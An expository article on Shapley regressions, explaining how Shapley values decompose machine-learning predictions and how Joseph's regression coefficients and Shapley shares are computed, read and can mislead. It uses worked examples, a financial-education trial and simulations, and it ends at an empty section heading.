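# Shapley regressions: how the coefficients and shares of a decomposed model are read, and where the readings fail

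## How Shapley values divide a prediction among input variables

A Shapley regression is a statistical check meant for machine-learning models such as neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees), which often predict well but are hard to interpret directly. The analyst uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to split each prediction into one contribution per input variable, then regresses the actual outcome on those contributions. Andreas Joseph of the Bank of England proposed the method in 2019. His paper now exists in three versions that differ considerably: the original, *Parametric inference with universal function approximators* (2020), and *From interpretability to inference* (December 2024).

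Anyone who relies on an opaque model will eventually want to know which inputs produced a given prediction, and whether the actual outcome supports their role in the model. A complete answer to the first question describes only the model, so it can leave the second, which is about the world, unanswered.

Shapley values explain what a model has learned, "regardless of whether the knowledge is correct or not", as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) wrote in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They used two models to predict whether an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic would survive. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each input separately, put her chance at 67%, against 32% for passengers in general. Her sex accounted for the whole rise, while her ticket class lowered the prediction. A neural network gave her a lower chance,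 because third class counted much more heavily against her. Each set of contributions correctly describes its own model, but at most one can be right about how much a third-class ticket affected survival on the ship. The researchers also let a neural network overfit a data set in which every input was irrelevant. The method still assigned contributions to the inputs, although the network predicted no better than chance.

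The data-generating process is the true relation behind the outcomes. Joseph (2024) writes it as the function $f$ in $y_i = f(x_i) + \eta_i$, where $y_i$ is the outcome for observation $i$, $x_i$ stands for its inputs and $\eta_i$ is noise with mean zero. The analyst cannot observe $f$ and has only a fitted model, $\hat f$. The model's parameters are little help in understanding $f$, since very different weights in a neural network can describe the same model.

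The training sample contains the observations used to fit the model. Predictions should be compared with real outcomes on the held-out sample, or test sample, which is kept out of the fitting. Each training observation, including its noise, affects the model's prediction for that same observation, so errors on the training sample don't behave like errors on new data. To avoid wasting observations, Joseph uses cross-fitting, which splits the data into several parts and holds out each part once while the model trains on the others.

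### The formula

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to models by treating the inputs as players and the prediction as the payoff. Their earlier work retrained the model on every subset of inputs, while their 2010 method keeps the fitted model and varies only its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods all represent a prediction as a baseline plus one term per input, and proposed Shapley values as the common standard under the name SHAP. A forerunner of that work,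 *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents the approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's.

Shapley values use coalitions because hiding one input at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss inputs that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so this simpler method wrongly treats both inputs as irrelevant. Either input alone is enough to make the result 1, so the effect of one is visible only when the other is also hidden.

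The Shapley value looks at all the cases. For input $k$ in a model with $n$ inputs, it is

$$\phi_k(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$, called a coalition, is any set of inputs, possibly empty, that leaves out $k$. The term $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model has the actual values of only the inputs in $S$. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when $k$ joins $S$. The fraction in front weights this change by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $k$ when the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ containing one other input, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both.

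For "1 OR 1", with each hidden value equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4 when both values are hidden and 1 otherwise. Each input adds 1/4 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so each receives the average, 1/8. Together they account for the rise from 3/4 to 1.

Repeating the calculation for every observation gives each input a column of Shapley values, called its Shapley component. A Shapley regression uses these columns as its regressors.

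### The properties that single it out

The argument for this average is that no other rule has all four of the following properties, a theorem of Shapley's that Štrumbelj and Kononenko restate. The contributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline $v(\emptyset)$, which is the prediction with every input missing. An input that changes nothing in any coalition gets zero. Two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition get the same amount. If a model is the sum of two models, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two, so an analyst can explain a forest tree by tree.

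*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) shows that monotonicity, equal treatment of equal inputs and the correct total are enough to force the Shapley formula. The other Shapley conditions follow from these three. Monotonicity, the key condition, means that if an input adds at least as much to every coalition in a new model as in the old one, its contribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee built their uniqueness result for model explanations on Young's version.

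These theorems apply to a given payoff function $v$, and a machine-learning model does not come with one. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what $v(S)$ means when $S$ leaves out some inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list many such decisions that researchers have made, with very different results, and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given $v$. But they are right that it does not help in choosing $v$, and a small example shows how much that choice can affect each input's share.

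### One prediction, three answers

For the model $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, the observation $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ gives the prediction $2 + 6 = 8$. A missing input takes a specified background value, which we first set to zero for both inputs.

With both inputs missing, the model returns 0. With only $x_1$ known it returns $2 + 2\cdot 0 = 2$, and with only $x_2$ known it returns $0 + 0\cdot 3 = 0$. There are two orders in which to reveal the inputs. If $x_1$ comes first it adds 2, and $x_2$ then adds 6. If $x_2$ comes first it adds nothing, and $x_1$ then adds 8. Averaging over the two orders,

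$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2+8)=5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(6+0)=3.$$

The contributions sum to 8, as they should. Now keep the model and the observation, and change only the background values.

| Background $(x_1, x_2)$ | Both missing | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
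| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The first input goes from having the larger share of the credit to having none, yet every row is correct. The contributions divide up the difference between the prediction of 8 and the model's output at the background. In the last row, $x_1$ has the same value in the observation and the background, so it cannot account for any of that difference.

The choice of background matters little for a linear model. The Shapley value of an input is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean, $\beta_k(x_k - \bar x_k)$, so a new background shifts the whole component by a constant, which the intercept of any later regression can absorb. The background matters more in the model above. With background values $b_1$ and $b_2$, the contribution of $x_1$ is $(x_1-b_1)\bigl(1+\tfrac{x_2+b_2}{2}\bigr)$. Because $b_2$ multiplies $x_1$,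 changing it alters how the contribution varies across observations.

Zero is often a bad background value because a variable's contribution can then depend on how the variable is coded. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) use a background of zeros to explain a linear model's prediction for one man. His sex, one of the model's inputs, contributes nothing if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model.

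### Background data

In practice, analysts usually fill in the missing inputs with values from many observations, called the background data. To find $v(S)$, they take each background observation, replace its inputs in $S$ with the values from the case under study, run the model, and average the predictions over all the background observations. The baseline is the model's average prediction on the background data. Each contribution is also an average, taken over the contributions computed with each background observation separately. If the background consists of the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the example above has a baseline of 1 and contributions of 4 and 3.

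Which observations to use depends on the comparison one wants. Using the training sample gives contributions relative to the model's average prediction for that sample. Chen and colleagues mention a background of older men, which can be used to explain why one older man's predicted mortality differs from that of his peers. For a randomised experiment, Joseph (2024) uses the control group, so the treatment's contribution is measured relative to no treatment. Joseph (2020) cautions that monotonicity is guaranteed to hold between two models only if they have the same baseline, and that contributions from models with very different baselines are hard to compare.

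Another choice is whether the filled-in values should fit the known ones. Interventional Shapley values ignore the known inputs when filling in the rest, so a person two metres tall may receive a weight of forty kilograms. The name comes from the study of causation, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the intervention changes only the numbers that enter the algorithm, not the outside world.

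Conditional Shapley values draw the missing inputs from their distribution given the known ones, so the two-metre person gets a body weight plausible for that height. Each known input then carries information about the inputs that correlate with it, so an input the model never uses can receive credit.

The literature's labels can mislead. Chen and colleagues use "marginal" to mean interventional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional expectations and then approximated these by assuming that the inputs are independent, which amounts to interventional filling. Joseph's 2020 text also refers to conditional expectations, but its values are interventional because its formula averages over the background data without conditioning. The text acknowledges that this assumes independence.

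### Listing interactions separately

In the first row of the table, the contributions of 5 and 3 add up to eight units, six of which come from the product $x_1x_2$. This product is zero whenever either input is zero. The Shapley value adds half of this joint effect to each input, so the contributions don't show how large the interaction is. That is fine for many purposes, but less suitable for an experiment where the analyst wants to know how much a treatment's effect varies with age, because that variation is itself an interaction.

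Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extended the formula to report such effects on their own. The analyst first chooses an order, the size of the largest group of inputs that will get a term. At order one the result is the ordinary Shapley value. At order two, every input has a main effect and every pair has an interaction. The main effect is the change in the prediction when the input joins the empty coalition. The interaction of inputs $i$ and $j$ starts from the quantity

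$$\delta_{ij}v(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

which is what the two add together to a coalition beyond the sum of what each adds to it alone. If they do not interact, it is zero. Its average over random orderings, with $S$ as the set of inputs that precede both, is the pair's term:

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\delta_{ij}v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

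In the worked example with a background of zeros, the main effects are 2 and 0 and the interaction is $8-2-0+0=6$. Adding half of the interaction to each main effect gives the ordinary Shapley values, 5 and 3. The main effects and the interaction also depend on the background. All three equal 2 when the background is (1, 1), and the interaction is zero when the background is (2, 0), because $x_1$ then equals its background value.

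All the terms together still sum to the prediction minus the baseline. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens, lacks this property once it includes interactions, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out. To keep the total correct, the terms of the highest order must also include the effects of interactions among more inputs than that order allows. For a model that is just the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with a background of zeros and an order of two, the main effects are zero and each of the three pairs receives a third of the prediction, though no pair has any effect without the third input. Raising the order to three would fix this but add more terms to the list.

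Joseph (2020) also claims that small interaction terms indicate that dependence between the inputs is of little concern, but this confuses interaction, a property of the model, with correlation, a property of the data. The model $x_1 + x_2$ has no interaction under interventional filling, however strongly its inputs correlate, yet conditional filling would divide its predictions differently. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the Shapley–Taylor formula works with either kind of filling, so the formula cannot determine which kind to use.

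### Computing the values

The number of coalitions doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have more than a million coalitions, and the model must be run over the background data for each one. Exact calculation is therefore impractical for most models, so analysts sample coalitions instead.

To estimate the Shapley value of an input $k$, Štrumbelj and Kononenko pick a random ordering of the inputs and a random background observation. In that observation, they overwrite the inputs that come before $k$ in the ordering with their actual values and run the model. They then overwrite $k$ as well and run the model again. The difference between the two predictions is one draw, and the average of many draws approaches the Shapley value. For a model whose output is a probability, it takes about 65,000 draws per input in the worst case to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value.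 On the synthetic data sets where they could compute the exact answer, about a thousand draws already gave a fairly small error. The method became slow with hundreds of inputs, and explaining a single prediction of one model for a heart-rhythm data set with 279 inputs took more than an hour on their laptop.

When only a few inputs are of interest, Joseph (2020) recommends grouping the others and treating the group as a single player. The model still uses all of its inputs, but the number of coalitions falls sharply.

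Shapley values can be computed much faster for models built from decision trees. A case reaches an end point of a tree, or leaf, through a short series of tests, and only the inputs in those tests can affect whether it arrives there. As Chen and colleagues explain, the tree algorithm uses only those inputs to calculate each leaf's part in the contributions, then adds up the results across leaves and trees. For interventional values, the answer is exact given the background data, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background observations. A second version approximates conditional values. When a test uses a missing input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training observations went each way. This is also fast, but the estimate is biased because the branches of a tree are an imperfect guide to how the inputs vary together.

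Conditional values are harder to compute for any kind of model, because the analyst must first estimate how each set of missing inputs depends on the known ones. Looking up matching cases soon fails because hardly anyone in a data set is exactly 5.879 feet tall (Chen and colleagues' example), and a second exact condition may leave only the person under study. Researchers are still working on better approximations, most recently in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

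Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, a popular sampling method, is easily confused with Shapley regression because it obtains Shapley values by running a weighted linear regression. Each data point in that regression is a coalition $S$, the dependent variable is the model's own output $v(S)$, and the slopes are the Shapley values for a single prediction. Joseph's regression instead uses observations as data points and regresses the actual outcome, which Kernel SHAP does not use, on the Shapley values.

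## The Shapley regression coefficient and the Shapley share

A Shapley regression has three stages, which Joseph (2020) lists as a recipe. The analyst fits the model on the training sample, then computes Shapley values for its predictions on the held-out sample. This produces one component for each input, and one for each interaction if the decomposition lists interactions separately. The last stage is an ordinary linear regression of the held-out outcomes on those components:

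$$y_i=\beta^S_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta^S_k\,\phi_k(x_i)+\varepsilon_i .$$

The Shapley regression coefficient $\beta^S_k$ is the slope on the component of input $k$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the outcome that the regression doesn't explain. If every slope were one and the intercept equalled the baseline, the regression would reproduce the model's own predictions, because the baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction. Least squares can give other values, so fitting the regression shows whether reweighting the contributions would have brought the predictions closer to the real outcomes. If all the coefficients are one, no reweighting would have improved the fit.

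A linear regression is enough even when the model is far from linear. Suppose electricity demand is high on both cold and hot days, and a model has learned this U-shape. A plot of demand against temperature shows a curve, but a plot of demand against temperature's contribution should show a straight line, because the contribution is high in both cold and hot weather. The coefficient is the slope of that line, so it relates to the scale of the whole learned curve, whatever its shape.

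Joseph (2024) estimates the intercept, while the equation in the 2020 version of the paper fixes it at the model's baseline. Estimating it is safer, because a fixed intercept can distort the slopes when held-out outcomes are higher than the baseline for reasons unrelated to the inputs. An estimated intercept absorbs that difference.

The components are estimates, because a different training sample would have produced a different model. The standard errors of the final regression don't account for this uncertainty, since they apply only to the components of the model at hand. Joseph (2024) measures it separately with a bootstrap. The analyst draws new training samples from the original one with replacement, refits the model on each, and records how much the Shapley values of the held-out observations vary.

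Slow learning also complicates testing whether a coefficient equals one. A large held-out sample can make the estimate precise enough to differ clearly from one, even though the coefficient would reach one with more training data. Joseph (2020) proposes using many folds, so that each model trains on nearly all the data. If the error falls in proportion to $m^{-\xi}$ as the number of observations $m$ grows, the number of folds should be $m^{1-2\xi}$, rounded up, plus one. Joseph applied this to 13,874 students from a randomised trial of financial education in Brazilian schools. For a random forest he estimated $\xi$ at 0.187, which means that halving the error takes about forty times as much data. The formula then gives 393 folds of about 35 students each, which requires training 393 forests.

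### Why the test is one-sided

For each component, Joseph tests the null hypothesis $\beta^S_k\le 0$. The test is one-sided because the component already includes the direction of the input's effect, whereas a test of an input in an ordinary regression usually allows for effects in both directions.

A model that predicts used-car prices might learn that older cars sell for less. Age might then contribute −£3,000 to the predicted price of an old car and +£3,000 to that of a nearly new one. If the model is right, cars with a higher contribution from age sell for more, so the coefficient is positive even though price falls with age. A negative coefficient would mean that cars with a lower contribution from age sell for more, given the other components. That would be evidence against what the model has learned about age, and it would not show that age lowers prices.

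When the test rejects the null, Joseph says the component is aligned with the outcome. The 2024 text goes further and accepts the alternative that the coefficient equals one. The test cannot justify that step, since a coefficient of 0.3 can also be reliably above zero. Joseph relies on a separate argument that, with unlimited data, a coefficient can only be zero or one.

Joseph (2020) expects negative coefficients to be mostly insignificant, even in a two-sided test, but his Brazilian results contain a clear exception. In a support vector machine predicting students' financial proficiency scores measured after the course began, the component for whether a student had repeated a school year had a coefficient of −6.98 (95% confidence interval −9.31 to −4.65). A table that marks only significant positive coefficients would leave this component unmarked, like an input with no detectable signal.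 Readers can tell the two apart by the coefficient or its p-value of 1.000.

### The size of the coefficient

In the car example, age accounts for a gap of £6,000 between the two predictions. If real prices differ by £6,000 when the other components are equal, the coefficient is one and the contribution has the right scale. If they differ by £12,000, the coefficient is two and the model understates the contribution. If they differ by £3,000, the coefficient is one half and the model overstates the contribution. If they don't differ, the coefficient is zero. Joseph (2019), in *Shapley regressions*, reads coefficients above and below one in this way. Joseph and Buckmann (2022), in slides on *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, call a coefficient above one under-reliance on the input and a coefficient below one over-reliance.

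Coefficients above one are common when the fitting method penalises complexity, because the penalty flattens the effects that the model learns. Random error in the contributions lowers the coefficient. Suppose a model's contributions equal the true ones plus unrelated error with the same variance. With a single component, the coefficient is one half, because half of the variation in the component has nothing to do with the outcome. The model "overstates" the contribution only in the sense that its values are too spread out, and they may still be right on average.

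A coefficient of one also describes only an average relationship. Suppose age contributes −1, 0 and 1 (in thousands of pounds) to the prices of three equally common kinds of car, while its true effects are −1.5, 1 and 0.5. The slope of the true effects on the contributions is exactly one, yet all three contributions are wrong. Joseph (2024) acknowledges that different distributions of contributions can lead to the same coefficient, and suggests checking the coefficient in separate regions of the data. Even this check would not show that the model's credit is correctly divided among correlated inputs.

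Joseph (2020) calls a component robust if the confidence interval for its coefficient excludes zero and includes one. This rule favours imprecise estimates. In the random forest for the Brazilian students, the component for the score before the course had a coefficient of 1.054 but failed because its interval ran from 1.019 to 1.090. The interaction between the course and a student's intention to save passed with a coefficient of only 0.672, because its interval ran from 0.328 to 1.016. Joseph also mentions the alternative of a fixed range, such as 0.9 to 1.1. That would reverse both results and seems more sensible when the sample is large.

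The coefficient gives neither the direction nor the size of an input's effect, no matter how close to one it is. If the coefficient for age is one, old cars could be cheaper or more expensive than newer ones, and the difference could be £6,000 or £6. Joseph (2020) concedes this, and Joseph and Buckmann describe the coefficients as "not really useful for communication" because they contain no information about scale.

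### The linear model as a first case

Joseph (2024) proves that the Shapley regression of a linear model returns the model itself, with every coefficient equal to one. This holds on the sample used to fit the model by least squares, but Joseph's procedure uses held-out data, where the result is different.

Suppose the training sample gives the model $\hat f(x)=a+\sum_k b^{\text{train}}_k x_k$. As before, the component of input $k$ is its slope times the input's distance from the background mean, $b^{\text{train}}_k(x_{ik}-\bar x_k)$. Now regress the held-out outcomes directly on the inputs, and call the resulting slopes $b^{\text{test}}_k$. Each component is only its input multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. A regression on the components must therefore produce the same fitted values as the regression on the inputs, with the shifts going into the intercept. The two regressions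 must agree on how much the fitted value changes when $x_k$ rises by one unit, so

$$\beta^S_k\,b^{\text{train}}_k=b^{\text{test}}_k ,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \beta^S_k=\frac{b^{\text{test}}_k}{b^{\text{train}}_k}.$$

This assumes that no training slope is zero and that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. If the training and test samples are the same, the two slopes are identical and every coefficient is exactly one, even for an input that is pure noise. If the slope is 0.5 on the training data and 1.0 on held-out data, the coefficient is 2.

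Multiplying a regressor by $b^{\text{train}}_k$ divides the standard error of its slope by the absolute value of that number. The t-statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error, is therefore

$$t_k=\frac{b^{\text{test}}_k/b^{\text{train}}_k}{\operatorname{se}(b^{\text{test}}_k)/|b^{\text{train}}_k|}=\operatorname{sign}(b^{\text{train}}_k)\,\frac{b^{\text{test}}_k}{\operatorname{se}(b^{\text{test}}_k)} .$$

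This is the t-statistic of the held-out slope, with its sign reversed if the training slope was negative. The 2024 proof divides by the slope without taking the absolute value, so a negative slope would give a negative standard error.

The table keeps the held-out slope at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.25, and changes only the training slope.

| Training slope | Held-out slope | Shapley regression coefficient | t-statistic |
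|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −2 | −4 |

The size of the training slope changes the coefficient but not the t-statistic. For a linear model, Joseph's test therefore checks whether the held-out data show a significant slope in the same direction as the training slope.

In the fourth row, the coefficient is 100 because the model barely used the input, and its small contributions must be multiplied by a large number to match the outcome. A large coefficient therefore doesn't show that an input is powerful. Nonlinear models can produce the same pattern. In the support vector machine for the Brazilian students, the interaction between the earlier score and the intention to save had a coefficient of 511 and was significant at the 5% level, although it made up less than a thousandth of the model's output.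 Joseph (2020) attributes such results to numerical instability.

The formula also shows why the test needs held-out data. On the training sample, the coefficient of a linear model can never be negative, because the component takes its direction from the slope being tested. A chance slope in either direction then counts as a positive result, so an irrelevant input passes a one-sided test at the 5% level about 10% of the time. The one-sided test is therefore invalid without splitting the sample, even in the linear case, although the 2020 text says that the test against zero remains valid. On held-out data, chance slopes in the training sample don't affect the new slope, and the rate returns to 5%. With cross-fitting, each fold has its own training slope, so a coefficient from the pooled data is a weighted average of several such ratios.

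### The Shapley share

To show how much each input matters to the model's output, Joseph reports a second quantity. The Shapley share of input $k$ over $m$ observations is

$$s_k=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\phi_k(x_i)|}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}|\phi_l(x_i)|}.$$

Buckmann and Joseph's working paper (2022), on which the slides draw, makes explicit that each input's absolute contribution is divided by the total for that observation before the results are averaged. Suppose a model has two inputs, and their absolute contributions are (2, 1) for one observation and (1, 1) for another. The first input accounts for 2/3 of the total in the first observation and 1/2 in the second, so its share is the average, 0.583. Summing the contributions before dividing would give 3/5, or 0.60.

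The difference is small here but can be large. Adding a third observation very close to the baseline, with absolute contributions of 0.01 and 0.09, lowers the first input's share to 0.422 but hardly changes the ratio of the sums, which becomes 0.590. The share weights all observations equally, even those where the model's prediction is close to the baseline, while the ratio of sums gives more weight to observations with large contributions. Either can be reasonable, but a reader comparing figures from two studies should check that both use the same measure.

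Absolute values are necessary because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. In the Brazilian random forest, the earlier score had by far the largest share, 0.381, but its average signed contribution was only 0.013, on a scale where the mean outcome is one. Joseph (2020) uses the signed average, which he calls the Shapley mean coefficient, to compare groups such as students who did and did not take the course. For models that output a probability, Joseph (2019) notes that dividing by the total is unnecessary because each contribution is already a change in probability.

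The Shapley share coefficient adds a sign and stars to the share:

$$\Gamma_k=\operatorname{sign}(\hat\beta^{\text{lin}}_k)\;s_k^{(*)} .$$

Each entry takes its sign from the input's slope $\hat\beta^{\text{lin}}_k$ in an ordinary linear regression of the outcome on the inputs. The stars show the component's significance level in the Shapley regression. In Joseph's 2020 tables, three stars mean 1%, two mean 5% and one means 10%. An entry therefore combines three calculations, and only the share is computed directly from the model's contributions.

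This makes the minus signs easy to confuse. In the random forest, having repeated a school year had a share of 0.019, a Shapley regression coefficient of 1.69 and a share coefficient of −0.019 with three stars. The minus sign comes from the linear regression, in which students who had repeated a year tended to score lower. In the support vector machine, the same input had a share coefficient of −0.008 without stars. That minus sign also comes from the linear regression, not from the Shapley regression coefficient of −6.98.

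The sign may mean little when an effect is U-shaped, such as that of temperature on electricity demand. The linear slope depends on whether the sample contains more cold days or more hot ones, and it can change sign while the learned curve stays the same.

Joseph also gives an upper limit for the standard error of a share, $1/\sqrt{2m}$, which is 0.006 for the 13,874 students. Because a share always lies between zero and one, the limit can be tightened to $1/(2\sqrt m)$, or 0.004. Both limits cover only the variation among observations for given Shapley values, not the variation from refitting the model, which can be much larger. For example, the share of the course itself was 0.051 in the random forest and 0.156 in the support vector machine.

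### What a share does not measure

Buckmann and Joseph warn that a share coefficient is not a marginal effect, meaning the change in the prediction per unit of an input, unless the model is linear. Even in a linear model the two can differ, because the share also depends on how widely each input varies. In the model $\hat f=x_1+x_2$, for example, a one-unit increase in either input raises the prediction by one. But if $x_1$ is either 10 or −10, $x_2$ is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, then the absolute contributions are always 10 and 1 with the whole sample as background data, so the shares are 0.909 and 0.091.

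The share also differs from a fraction of variance, because it uses the absolute values of the contributions, while variance squares them and so gives the larger input more weight. In the same model, $x_1$ contributes 100 of the 101 units of variance in the predictions, or 99%, but has a share of 91%.

The shares also contain no information about accuracy, because their formula does not include the outcome. Randomly shuffling the held-out outcomes would make the model's accuracy collapse but leave every share unchanged. Buckmann and Joseph distinguish an input's importance for the predictions from its importance for the model's performance, which permutation importance measures by shuffling the input's values and recording how much performance deteriorates. They add that the two kinds of importance become more alike as a model becomes more accurate. The two need not become equal, however.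 If the real outcome were exactly $x_1+x_2$, the model above would be perfect, and $x_1$ would account for 99% of its accuracy as measured by explained variance, but the share of $x_1$ would still be 91%.

An input can have a large share and a significant coefficient but still have little to do with the outcome. In the Brazilian study, Joseph (2020) singled out four of the neural network's inputs and grouped the rest as "others". This group had a share of 0.306, second only to the earlier score, and its component was significant at the 5% level. But its Shapley regression coefficient was only 0.043, which means that the regression had to shrink the group's contributions to about a twenty-third of their size to fit the real scores. Nearly a third of the model's output therefore came from a component that was only weakly related to the outcome. The component's significance was evidence only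 that the relation was not zero, and with nearly 14,000 students, even a faint relation can be significant.

Joseph then retrained the network on only the four selected inputs. Their coefficients lay between 0.996 and 1.048, and all four components met his standard for robustness. The share coefficient doesn't include the regression coefficient, so this is a good argument for printing the two together, as Joseph does in the full tables.

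The printed p-values for the positive coefficients in those tables match a two-sided test, although Joseph describes a one-sided test. For example, the coefficient of 0.043 has a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.035, and a one-sided test would give about half that p-value. The significance stars on these coefficients are therefore based on a stricter test than the one described.

### Other methods with similar names

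The name "Shapley value regression" usually refers to an older method that does divide up accuracy. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, wanted to compare the importance of correlated predictors in a linear regression. Correlation can make the coefficients unreliable and make a useful predictor appear to contribute negatively to the fit. They applied the Shapley value with the predictors as players. The payoff of a coalition is the $R^2$, or proportion of variance explained, of a regression that uses only its predictors. A predictor's contribution is the average increase in $R^2$ when it joins a coalition.

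Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, simulated three correlated inputs with true slopes of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1, fitted regressions on 50 observations and tested them on another 50. The full regression had an $R^2$ of 0.92, which the method divided into 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14 for the three inputs. The third part is negative because a regression on that input alone did worse on the test data than a constant prediction of zero, with an $R^2$ of −0.43, while adding the input to the other two made almost no difference. A Shapley share, by contrast, can't be negative, because it is an average of absolute values divided by their total.

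Dividing $R^2$ exactly among $p$ inputs takes about $2^p$ regressions, each with a different set of inputs, whereas Joseph keeps one fitted model and runs a single regression on its components. Bell and colleagues stress that attributing a model's performance is a very different task from attributing a single prediction, as SHAP does. They note that researchers have independently rediscovered the division of $R^2$ many times under various names.

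Joseph mentions Lipovetsky and Conklin's work in all three versions of his paper and sees no risk of confusion. That seems optimistic, because a reader who searches for his method can easily end up at *The Shapley Value Approach*, a documentation page for a software package called Shapley Value Regression, where the name refers to the division of $R^2$.

The weighted regression inside Kernel SHAP only computes Shapley values, so it could carry out the second stage of Joseph's procedure. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines this use of regression with random sampling. The method fits a flexible function to the payoffs of sampled coalitions, computes that function's Shapley values, and uses the samples to correct for the function's errors. A better estimator of this kind would give a Shapley regression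 more accurate components, but it would not test them against the outcome.

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) uses the name in yet another sense. Its method, ViaSHAP, trains a model to produce the Shapley values directly and adds them up to obtain the prediction, so the values don't have to be calculated separately afterwards.

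## Simulated data: how coefficients and shares change with sample size

In the Brazilian study, nobody knows which inputs and interactions really affected the students' scores, so there is no way to check whether the Shapley regression picked out the right ones. A simulation solves this problem because the analyst writes the data-generating process. Joseph (2020) simulated a randomised experiment with the outcome

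$$y=t+t\,z_1+z_1z_2+\eta .$$

The treatment $t$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The subject's characteristics, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent and standard normal, and $\eta$ is noise. Treatment changes the outcome by $1+z_1$, so it raises the outcome by one on average but lowers it for the 16% of subjects with $z_1$ below −1. $z_2$ affects the outcome only through its product with $z_1$.

Joseph trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on samples of 10 to 10,000 observations, with 25 simulated data sets of each size. A support vector machine bases its predictions on how similar a case is to the training observations. He gave the models only the three raw inputs, so they had to learn the products from the data.

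A full decomposition of three inputs has seven components: one for each input, one for each pair and one for all three together. Only $t$, $t z_1$ and $z_1z_2$ are real here. A model that had learned the process perfectly would set the four spurious components to zero.

This classification depends on the background data. It is correct if the background is a large untreated group, as Joseph (2024) recommends for experiments. If the background is the whole sample, half of the background subjects are treated, so knowing only $z_1$ changes the expected outcome by $z_1/2$. The component of $z_1$ alone is then real, although the data-generating process is the same.

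### What the models learned

In all three models, the coefficients of the real components approached one as the sample grew. The coefficients of the spurious components showed no pattern of convergence, but their 99% confidence intervals always included zero. Joseph (2024) concludes that an analyst can tell real components from spurious ones with "a few hundred to a thousand" observations, depending on the model.

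The shares changed more smoothly than the coefficients as the sample grew. Because a share averages absolute values, even a spurious component has a positive share in a small sample. The shares of spurious components shrank towards zero with more data, while those of the real components approached their true values. The largest true share, above one half, belongs to $z_1z_2$ because it is the only real component that is not zero for untreated subjects.

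With 1,000 observations, every model had a clearly significant component for $t z_1$, but this did not mean that every model had learned the right shape. The support vector machine reproduced the true straight line almost perfectly with only 100 observations. The random forest still had difficulty reproducing it, because trees predict in steps and need many steps to approximate a smooth slope.

An earlier simulation in Joseph (2019) shows that weak effects can take much longer to appear. One of its processes was

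$$y=2+2x_1^2+2x_1x_2+x_1+x_2+0.5x_3+\text{noise},$$

with 50 repetitions at each of five sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. Using the known formula, Joseph converted each model's Shapley values into estimates of these coefficients. The neural network and the support vector machine were close to the truth at most sample sizes. The random forest learned the strong interaction $x_1x_2$ early but needed far more data for the weak input $x_3$, because a tree tends to split first on the inputs that reduce its error most. A component that looks like noise at 1,000 observations may therefore be a real one that the model has not yet learned.

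### Does the theory guarantee this?

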